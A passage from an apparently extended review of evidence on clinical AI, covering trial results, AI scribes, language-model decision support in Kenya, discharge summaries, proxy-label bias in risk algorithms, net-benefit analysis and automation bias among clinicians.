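The other large trial to show a benefit that patients would notice comes from China, where researchers randomised hospitals treating 21,603 people with strokes to use decision-support software or not. Over the next three months, patients at the hospitals with the software had 26% fewer new strokes, heart attacks and deaths from vascular disease (7% to 42%). Ong and colleagues pooled this trial with two much smaller trials of other image-based software and found the same 26% reduction, but the pooled result was no longer statistically significant if they left out any one of the three.

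### Why most published trials are positive

Someone who only counted trials would conclude that clinical AI usually works.

| Review | Field | Trials | Favourable | Low risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | All, to November 2023 | 86 | 70 (81%) | Not assessed |
| Ceccarelli and colleagues | All, to January 2026 | 54 | 40 (74%) | 16 |
| Ong and colleagues | Cardiovascular, to April 2026 | 31 | 22 (71%) | 7 |

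Some trials appear in more than one of these reviews, so the three figures don't independently confirm one another.

Counting successes and failures gives every trial equal weight, regardless of size. The stethoscope trial includes 92% of the patients in the cardiovascular review but counts as one failure, while a trial with 27 patients counts as one success.

Most of the successes concern surrogate endpoints, which are usually closer to what the software does and so easier to change. All six cardiovascular trials that measured the time a task took found that AI reduced it. Only three of the 31 trials had death, new vascular events or the return of a disease as their main outcome, and all three were positive. Researchers seldom measure what happens to patients, but these results don't show that AI fails when they do.

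Small trials add to the problem. In Han and colleagues' review, 54 of the 86 trials took place at a single centre, and the median trial had 359 patients. Suppose a trial of that size tests detection software, and doctors find something in 40% of patients without it. The measured gain will be statistically significant only if it exceeds about ten percentage points. If the true gain is five points, any significant gain will be at least about double that. Single centres may also have unusually keen staff and more help from the developer than a typical hospital. Just four groups ran 24 of the 37 gastroenterology trials, most of which tested polyp detection.

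Unpublished failures could inflate the share of positive trials further. Suppose researchers run 100 trials, 40 succeed, and journals publish all 40 successes but only 15 of the 60 failures. Then 73% of the published trials are positive, about the share these reviews found. Nobody knows how many failures are missing. Han and colleagues cite a search of a US trial registry that found 627 trials of AI technology, only nine of which could readily be identified as published. Many of the rest were probably still running, and others may have appeared in journals without a link to the registry, so we can't infer from this search how many trials failed.

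The definition of success is also loose. Ceccarelli and colleagues classified each trial by its main outcome, the size of the effect and the trial researchers' own interpretation, which tends to be favourable. The classification is not always consistent. One trial found that AI-supported therapy for back pain was no worse than therapy by telephone, and the review counts it as positive. Another found that an AI diabetes-prevention programme was no worse than human coaching, but the review counts it as neutral. The review also lists 16 results for decision-support tools (11 positive, three neutral, one mixed and one negative) from only 15 trials. The true share of positive results may not be far from 74%, but differences of a few percentage points between reviews or between kinds of AI shouldn't be given much weight.

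## Are language models in the clinic delivering what was promised?

AI scribes save clinicians some minutes a day, though less than early reports suggested, and seem to leave them less exhausted. In Kenya, a language model that checks clinicians' decisions improved their notes and treatment plans, but a randomised trial found no clear improvement in patients' recovery. Doctors in London rated AI-drafted discharge summaries higher than those their colleagues wrote, though only in a test on past hospital stays. The evidence is weakest for chatbots that patients use on their own.

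### How a scribe writes the note

Unlike dictation software, which types only what a doctor dictates, an ambient scribe records the whole consultation, transcribes it, and uses a language model to select what goes into the draft note. In the product described in JUCM, an urgent-care journal, clinicians can highlight part of the draft to see the corresponding transcript or hear the recording.

Because a scribe interprets the conversation, it can omit details, attribute them to the wrong person or make them up, as *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out. The note can contain these errors even when the transcript is perfect. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) gives an example from a preprint whose researchers ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In a staged consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint and then decided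 on a wrist brace instead, but one scribe's note recorded the splint as applied.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. In a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), there was one mild adverse event, and doctors reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", though they could only report the errors they noticed.

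### Time saved

Microsoft reported that clinicians at Northwestern Medicine spent 24% less time drafting notes with its scribe, DAX, according to Healthcare IT News' *Ambient AI doesn't improve efficiency across the board, study finds*. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that scribes cut documentation time by 69% in simulated consultations. Studies of real clinics with a comparison group have found less time saved.

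The UCLA trial randomly assigned 238 doctors to use DAX, its rival Nabla, or neither for two months. Nabla cut the time doctors spent in notes by 9.5% relative to the comparison group. DAX cut it by 1.7%, which chance could easily explain, and the confidence interval ruled out a saving of more than 9.4%. Doctors in the trial used DAX in a third of visits, while Microsoft reported use in at least half of visits at Northwestern. If savings are proportional to use, a 24% saving with DAX used in half of visits would fall to 16% with it used in a third, still well above the trial's upper limit.

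The largest study is Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues' *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (2026), which followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres, 1,809 of whom got an AI scribe. The scribe saved 16 minutes of documentation time, or about 10%, for every eight hours of scheduled patient care. Time spent on records outside working hours did not change significantly. Clinicians who used the scribe for at least half their visits saved 27 minutes, but they may have used it more because it suited their work.

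| Where | Comparison | Time on notes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated consultations | With and without a scribe | −69% |
| Northwestern, DAX | Microsoft's own figure | −24% |
| University of Chicago | Users and similar non-users | more than −15% |
| Singapore | Same clinicians with and without a scribe | −15% |
| Five US centres | Changes among users and non-users | −10% |
| UCLA, Nabla | Randomised | −9.5% |
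| UCLA, DAX | Randomised | −1.7% (not significant) |

The Chicago figure comes from UChicago Medicine's *Studies suggest ambient AI saves time, reduces burnout and fosters patient connection*. In Singapore, observers timed nine clinicians for Tan and Heng's *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (2026). Documentation time fell from 5.3 minutes per consultation to 4.5, but the total time per patient did not change significantly. Clinicians looked at the patient for 77% of the consultation, up from 70%, which patients may value more than a shorter visit.

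A second randomised trial, at the University of Wisconsin, found a somewhat larger time saving. It gave 66 clinicians Abridge's scribe in three waves, in random order. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that the trial accepted only clinicians who were willing to use the scribe, and that they used it for a median of 71% of notes. A hospital that buys scribes for everyone should probably expect a saving closer to the one at UCLA.

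When clinicians spend less time writing notes, their colleagues may spend more time reading them. The review *For the record* reports that notes grew longer in several studies in which clinicians spent less time on them. Studies of the writer's time don't count the time the next doctor spends reading those longer notes.

### Exhaustion and billing

Some of the most striking claims are about burnout. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days of using an AI scribe. The study had no comparison group, so some of the fall may be due to enthusiasm for a new tool or an easier month.

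The randomised trials found effects in the same direction. At UCLA, task load fell by 32 to 40 points on a 400-point scale, although the interval for Nabla just included zero. In Wisconsin, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56% at the start to 35% at the end, but professional fulfilment did not improve significantly. Clinicians in both trials knew whether they had a scribe, and those who wanted to keep it had a reason to answer favourably. Still, only clinicians can report their own exhaustion, and the effect did not fade during the Wisconsin trial.

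Hospitals also gain financially. Rotenstein and colleagues estimated that each clinician with a scribe brought in $167 more in visit revenue per month and saw about one extra patient every two weeks. A study at the University of California, San Francisco, found that doctors with scribes saw 2.8% more patients a week but billed 5.8% more work units. About half of the increase in work units therefore came from billing more per visit.

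Fuller notes may let doctors charge for work they already did but didn't record. In Wisconsin, professional coders found that billing diagnoses matched the notes better when an AI scribe had helped write the notes (6.9 against 5.9 on a 10-point scale). In the UCSF study, insurers did not reject more claims. But a patient or insurer who pays more for the same visit does not benefit from the better notes. The clearest saving was in Wisconsin, where the number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35 and costs fell by $4.4 million.

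A commentary quoted in The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* warns that if hospitals fill the saved minutes with appointments, clinicians may lose the relief that is the best reason for having a scribe.

### A second opinion in Nairobi

Penda Health runs a chain of clinics in Kenya where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's typed notes to a language model and returns comments on the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment.

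The first version, introduced in 2024, required officers to click a button and choose what they wanted comments on. They used it in only about 60% of visits, and often ignored advice that was correct. The second version ran automatically whenever an officer finished a section of the record. A green tick meant no concerns, and a yellow bell offered advice that the officer could open or ignore. A red warning popped up, and the officer had to acknowledge it before continuing but could still reject the advice. Penda used OpenAI's GPT-4o because slower models might answer after the patient had left for the pharmacy.

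*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the second version over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda divided the officers at each clinic between a group with the tool and a group without it, in a way equivalent to randomisation. Independent physicians, who didn't know which officers had the tool, then rated the notes from 5,666 visits. In the main study period, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). That is about one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14.

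The pop-ups weren't enough on their own. At first, officers who saw the red warnings left about as many problems uncorrected as officers whose warnings were hidden, and diagnostic errors fell by only 6%, a drop that could be due to chance. Penda then made the software faster, appointed colleagues to promote it, and showed officers how they ranked at resolving red warnings. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the group whose warnings were hidden. Nobody tested the pop-ups with and without these changes against each other, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from interrupting officers and how much from coaching them.

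The physicians judged the notes without seeing the patients. AI Consult prompts officers to write more down, so a visit could get a better rating even if the care was the same. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

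A stronger design has physicians examine the same patients. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used this design at two Nigerian clinics and added laboratory tests for common conditions, which can reveal a wrong diagnosis even when the note is well written.

### What happened to the patients

In the first Kenyan study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said eight days later that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could explain the difference, and Penda reached fewer than four in ten patients for this follow-up.

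Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then measured recovery directly (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomised 103 officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and analysed 9,347 of their patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

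The adjustment reverses the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other group. Adjusting for this imbalance is reasonable, and the researchers' best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. But a benefit that appears only after adjustment is weak evidence, as it was in the Saudi sepsis trial.

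Experts again rated the AI group's notes more highly, including the diagnoses and treatment plans. But the groups did not differ detectably in the correct use of antibiotics for fever, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition. Most people who visit such clinics get better whatever the officer does. In the first study, physicians found diagnostic errors in about a third of visits without the tool, while treatment failed for only 2% of patients in the trial.

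Measuring treatment failure within 14 days would also miss some later benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. A missed heart defect may not cause treatment failure in that time, but it could matter a great deal later. One case can't show how often the tool helps.

The trial may also have understated the tool's benefit. The trial began four days after the first study ended, in largely the same clinics. Unless officers stayed in their original groups, some in the comparison group had already spent weeks learning from the warnings. Officers also had no added incentives to act on the advice. Experts judged 92% of 1,000 red warnings to be mostly or definitely sound and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But officers followed the advice fully in only 20%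 of cases and partly in 57%.

The tool cost four US cents per patient, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. At that price, even a very small health benefit could justify using it, as long as it doesn't cause harms too rare for a trial of this size to detect.

### Discharge summaries

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a summary for the patient's family doctor, and these summaries are often poor. In *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* (2026), Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues collected summaries for 1,294 past stays at five London hospitals, using the original for half the stays and a GPT-4o mini draft for the rest. Twelve doctors rated the summaries without knowing which were which. They would have signed off 92% of the AI drafts with minor changes at most, compared with 70% of the original summaries,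 according to Imperial College London.

Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, reports that 26% of the AI drafts scored 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or wrong information, compared with 45% of the doctors' summaries. The 26% figure means that at least 18% of the AI drafts were both acceptable with minor changes and potentially harmful at that level. A minor change may remove the danger if the doctor notices it, but a doctor with a ward full of patients may check less carefully than the raters, who were checking summaries as a task in itself.

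A Dutch hospital got a less favourable result with a tool built into its record system. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries, one by AI and one by a doctor for the same stay. The AI summaries were shorter, about as correct and less complete. Both reviewers trusted 85% of them, compared with 96% of the doctors' summaries. The Dutch doctors may simply have written better summaries than the London doctors, so a hospital can't assume either result applies to it.

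Neither comparison measured the time doctors saved or what happened to patients after they went home. In a ten-week pilot at Stanford, 11 doctors used summaries from a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in live care. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports modest time savings and less burnout, but the pilot was too small to be conclusive.

### Patients who ask a chatbot

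A patient who asks a chatbot for advice has no clinician to check the answer. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three language models, including GPT-4o, and the rest used whatever source they liked. The models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the comparison group.

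The models had the relevant knowledge, but participants didn't get the benefit of it because they left out important details and the models offered several possibilities without making clear which mattered. However, the participants were acting out written cases, and someone who is really ill may describe the symptoms better, or worse if they are frightened.

All three models are now old. A newer model that asked better questions might fix this problem, but more medical knowledge alone would not, because the old models already identified the conditions when they had the full description. Handler describes research from 2025 in which models did worse when they had to ask follow-up questions and deal with incomplete information. But in simulated consultations, some conversational systems matched or outperformed doctors on qualities such as empathy and honesty. Few studies follow real users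 to see whether chatbots reduce missed diagnoses or improve health.

### Why general-purpose models are hard to validate

Researchers can compare a sepsis alert's single output with whether the patient developed sepsis. AI Consult, by contrast, may comment on a cough, a rash and a missing blood-pressure reading in the same morning. Each may have several acceptable answers, and the model's answer can change with the wording of the officer's note or of Penda's instructions.

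If a trial the size of Penda's studied only a disease that affects one visitor in 1,000, it would include about five cases in each group, too few to show even a large improvement. Broad outcomes such as death and hospital admission are also rare in primary care, and Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in them would take more than 100,000 patients. If researchers measure many outcomes, some will differ by chance. In Penda's trial, officers with the tool classified fewer patients as at risk of diabetes (50% against 54%). The difference could reflect harm, chance or, as the researchers suggest, the model identifying some of those patients as already having diabetes.

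The product can also change during the test. Afshar and Baumann warn that a vendor can update a scribe without telling the hospital, so the version in week 15 may behave differently from the one in week 2. Their team monitored daily documentation and usage figures and investigated any sudden changes. This can catch a scribe that suddenly slows doctors down, but probably not one that starts leaving out allergies.

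The Kenyan and London studies used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which stronger models have since replaced. The newer models should make fewer factual errors and may catch problems that the older ones missed. But most of GPT-4o's red warnings in Kenya were already sound, and officers often didn't act on them. A better model won't change that unless officers trust it more or have more time to respond.

Regulators mostly classify these products by their intended use, so products built on the same model can fall under different rules. In the United States, a tool like AI Consult, which covers a wide range of illnesses, might qualify for the decision-support exemption described earlier. The exemption doesn't cover sepsis alerts or advice to patients. In Britain, a London hospital trust is using NHS England's discharge-summary tool as a Class I medical device, according to EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show*.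 Class I is the lowest-risk category, and manufacturers generally certify their own products in it.

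## Were the systems given the right goal?

In several cases the goal was wrong. Developers often train a model to predict something that is easy to measure, and hospitals then use the prediction to decide something else. For example, an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care predicted medical costs accurately, but Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score.

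### Predicting costs to find illness

Many US health systems offer extra help to patients with complex illnesses, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The help is expensive, so they use software to decide who gets it. Tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, with records from a large academic hospital for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores for the extra help, and asked family doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

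The model learned to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year (its label), and race was not among its inputs. The scores looked fair when judged on costs. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than White patients with the same score.

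The explanation is that Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but those who can't get time off work or don't trust doctors use less care, and doctors may also treat Black patients differently. Someone who sees fewer specialists costs less without being any healthier, so an accurate cost forecast underestimates how ill that person is.

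To measure the effect on selection, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real algorithm could not be expected to match that, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

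| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could defend any of these labels. The programme was partly meant to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted costs. Yet the choice of label could nearly double the share of Black patients in the top group.

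Doctors made the final decisions on enrolment but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then tried a label that combined health with costs, without changing the inputs or training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The scores became fairer, but the analysis used stored records and so could not show whether anyone's health improved.

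When a model is trained to predict a poor proxy for the real goal, extra data can also make its selections worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used a synthetic version of the hospital's data to train two models to predict costs. One used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic illnesses the next year, and it selected more Black patients.

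Past spending helps to predict future spending partly because it reflects how easily a patient can get care. If two people are equally ill but only one lives near a specialist, adding last year's bills to the model moves that person up the list. Including the bills therefore improves the cost forecast but worsens the choice of patients.

The same kind of error has occurred elsewhere in medicine. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) describes the Framingham score, which doctors used to decide who should take cholesterol-lowering drugs. The score predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure, which was more common among Black people. The American Heart Association's newer equations include heart failure. Epic's first sepsis model also had a label problem, because training it on billing codes rewarded it for detecting antibiotic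 orders.

### How much does a false alarm matter?

Even with a good label, somebody has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each true one. The AUROC contains no such judgement. Net benefit does, and it comes from a method called decision curve analysis that Vickers and Elkin proposed in 2006:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients, and p is the risk at which acting becomes worthwhile. As with the ovarian-tumour model in the opening section, a p of 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for each true one. Each false alarm therefore counts as 0.1 / 0.9, or one-ninth, of a true one.

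In the Tufts test of Epic's second sepsis model, Tuttle and colleagues counted 1,049 cases of sepsis in 31,951 hospital stays. At an alert threshold of 25, the model flagged 650 of those cases in advance and raised false alerts in about 3,830 other stays.

| p | A false alert counts as | Net benefit per stay | True alerts minus weighted false ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1/19 of a true one | +0.014 | about 450 |
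| 10% | 1/9 | +0.007 | about 220 |
| 20% | 1/4 | −0.010 | about −310 |

At a p of 10%, the alerts are worth as much as 220 true alerts with no false ones. Their net benefit falls to zero when p equals the positive predictive value, which was 14.5%, and at a p of 20% the hospital would be better off without them. The model, the patients and the AUROC of 0.86 are the same in every row.

The right value of p depends on what staff do when an alert arrives. If a nurse only takes another set of vital signs, 5% may be reasonable. If every flagged patient gets intravenous antibiotics and fluids, a hospital might want 20%, and it could raise the alert threshold rather than scrap the model. If p is below about 1.5%, checking every patient is better than using the model at this threshold, because the model misses 399 cases.

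Net benefit can still overstate a system's value, because it counts every true alert as useful. If doctors were already treating half of the 650 patients and the alerts for that half achieved nothing, net benefit at a p of 10% would fall from +0.007 to −0.003. The calculation also counts each stay only once. When Tuttle and colleagues judged predictions hour by hour, only about 4% of the positive ones were correct, so acting on an individual alert would be worthwhile only if p were below 4%.

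A large gain in accuracy may also bring very little benefit. Coots and colleagues compared two simple models for deciding who should have a blood test for diabetes, one of which included race. The model with race was much better calibrated, but 94% of people got the same advice from both. Most of the others had a risk close to the threshold for testing, where having the test makes little difference. The researchers roughly estimated that including race raised the total benefit of screening by 0.2%.

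They make a similar argument against requiring an algorithm to recommend treatment at the same rate in every racial group. The recommended threshold for a lung-cancer scan is a risk of 2%. In a US trial, 62% of White participants were above it, compared with 74% of Black, 36% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian participants. To screen 62% of each group, doctors would have to scan Hispanic and Asian people with a risk as low as 1.2%, but Black people only if their risk was above about 2.6%. Some Black people would then miss a scan that was likely to help them, while some Hispanic and Asian people would have one likely to do more harm than good. The argument is convincing if the risk estimates are accurate for every group, but a biased label would make them inaccurate.

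### Accurate predictions that do harm

A prediction describes what will probably happen to a patient if care continues as before, but a doctor needs to know how a treatment would change that outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that mistaking one for the other can hurt patients while the model appears to work well.

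Their example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital treats 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. After six months, 70 of the first group and 40 of the second are alive. A model trained on these records correctly predicts six-month survival rates of 70% and 40%. To spare patients the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those with a more than 50% chance of surviving six months.

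But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose radiotherapy had made no difference to survival in the slow-growing group but doubled it in the fast-growing group. Under the new policy, 70 patients with slow-growing tumours still survive, but only 20 with fast-growing tumours do, so the model has led to 20 extra deaths.

The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better, with its AUROC rising from 0.65 to 0.75, because the hospital has stopped treating patients it could have saved. When a model sorts patients into just two groups, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Before the change, 70 of the 110 survivors were in the group with the better forecast, and 60 of the 90 patients who died were in the group with the worse one. Afterwards, the figures are 70 of 90 and 80 of 110.

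A useful alert can have the opposite effect. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would deteriorate without an alert, and acting on the alert prevents 20 of the 40 deteriorations in the high-risk group.

| Model | Bad outcomes before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy model | 90 deaths, then 110 | 0.65, then 0.75 |
| Deterioration alert | 50 deteriorations, then 30 | 0.70, then 0.60 |

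A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would keep the harmful model and drop the useful one. Calibration doesn't distinguish them either, since both models predicted 40% for the group whose care changed, and the observed rate was 20% in both cases. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it has made no difference to outcomes, because treatment either stayed the same or changed only for patients the change couldn't help.

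The proofs cover a simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. In simulations, AUROC rose for some harmful models even when treatment effects were ordinary in size, and it sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

The risk is greatest when a prediction of a poor outcome leads to less care. For example, doctors already use prognostic scores in small-cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. Sepsis and deterioration alerts, by contrast, mostly direct more care to high-risk patients. If that care helps, the alert's AUROC should fall, so the more likely mistake is to abandon an alert that works.

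Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction harder to detect. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A prognostic model estimates a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, as do others like them. When the developer retrains the model on these deaths, its estimate falls to 0%. Even if ECMO has since improved enough to save such patients, the hospital's data can't show it, because none of them receives the treatment.

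These examples are hypothetical, and neither paper estimates how often such harm occurs, which would be difficult to measure. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that some of these predictions don't change the outcome. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the prediction was right, but nobody can tell that from the death.

A better goal is to predict the difference that treatment makes:

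benefit = P(survival if treated) − P(survival if untreated)

In the radiotherapy example, the effect of treatment is 0 for slow-growing tumours and 20 percentage points for fast-growing ones, so selecting patients by this effect identifies the right ones. The effect is much harder to estimate, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. Developers need data from large randomised trials, or records that capture every important reason why doctors treated some patients and not others. Both papers also recommend testing models in cluster-randomised trials.

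The cost algorithm had this problem as well. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the health systems wanted to find the patients who would gain most from extra care, and assumed these were the patients with the greatest needs. Changing the label from costs to illness didn't test that assumption.

### Surrogate endpoints as targets

A surrogate endpoint can be a good sign of health until people start trying to improve it. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that intensive-care models typically predict conditions that treatment can change, such as low blood pressure within the next six hours, and that few of these models have improved the outcomes that matter to patients. Low blood pressure is a sign of danger in sepsis, but staff can often raise it with fluids and drugs, and the patient may still be no more likely to survive.

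Time to antibiotics has a similar weakness if a hospital measures it only in patients with sepsis, because the hospital could get an excellent result by immediately giving antibiotics to everyone the software flags. At the Tufts threshold, about 3,830 of the 4,480 patients treated would not have sepsis, and the measure would exclude them all. Screening programmes that count the cancers or adenomas they find have the same problem, because overdiagnosed cancers and small, low-risk growths also raise the counts.

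### Can proxies be made to work?

Developers can't avoid proxies altogether because, as Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge, health has many dimensions and no single, precise measure. Deaths are an objective measure but are often too rare to use. Banning proxies would rule out most medical research, including trials that have led to good treatments.

A more practical approach, supported by the case of the cost algorithm, is to choose a proxy and then check it against the outcomes that matter. The hospital already had the blood tests and diagnoses that revealed the bias, and fixing it required only a new label. Where the true outcome is expensive to collect, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest that developers collect it for a small group of patients and use that group to test their choices. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets*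 reports that a method for comparing possible labels could identify the least biased one using 1,024 patients from the health-cost data, about 3% of those available.

Such checks have to make the right comparison. The cost algorithm's problem appeared only when the researchers compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. It did not show up in avoidable costs, even though the extra care is meant to prevent emergencies. The top 3% of patients accounted for 18.7% of avoidable costs when the model predicted total costs and 18.2% when it predicted chronic illnesses, so the choice of label made almost no difference on that test.

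Testing against stored records also can't show what will happen once staff act on a proxy. The radiotherapy model would pass any test on the hospital's old data, because its predictions were correct for those patients, all of whom received treatment. When a model is used to decide who gets treatment, the test has to include what happens to the patients who are denied it.

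## Can clinicians and hospitals catch the errors?

Clinicians catch some errors, but in experiments wrong AI output has made them less accurate than they were without AI. Explanations and training did not solve the problem. Hospitals can find faults that no individual doctor would notice, yet about four in ten of the US hospitals that used predictive models in 2023 did not report checking their accuracy on local patients. Monitoring a model after launch is also difficult because an alert that prevents the event it predicted looks like a false alarm.

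### What wrong advice does

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed an AI system had made. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 80% of the mammograms with a correct suggestion and 20% of those with a wrong one. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

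These figures probably overstate the danger in practice. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient was at risk. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of the 12 the radiologists would have got right without one. A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found that false marks on brain scans strongly influenced inexperienced readers but had no effect on very experienced ones.

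Clinicians can also be misled when the software fails to mark a cancer. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that their median sensitivity for cancers the software had missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Eye-tracking showed that the readers spent less time looking at those cancers when the software had left them unmarked, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The researchers had deliberately chosen many cases that the software got wrong. In the Swedish MASAI trial, any such lapses would have counted against the AI group, but interval cancers did not increase in that group.

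Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three of the cases for half the doctors. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others over all six cases after adjustment, so the loss on the three flawed cases was probably about twice as large. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

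| Task | Compared with | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with wrong AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorising mammograms, least experienced readers | Correct suggestions | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Categorising mammograms, most experienced readers | Correct suggestions | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Finding cancers the software missed | No AI | 71% | 39% |
| Diagnosing respiratory failure, biased model | No AI | 73.0% | 61.7% |
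| Six written cases, errors in three | Error-free advice | 84.9% | 73.3% |

Doctors may be no more easily misled by AI than by other people. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from AI or a human expert.

### Why explanations did not help

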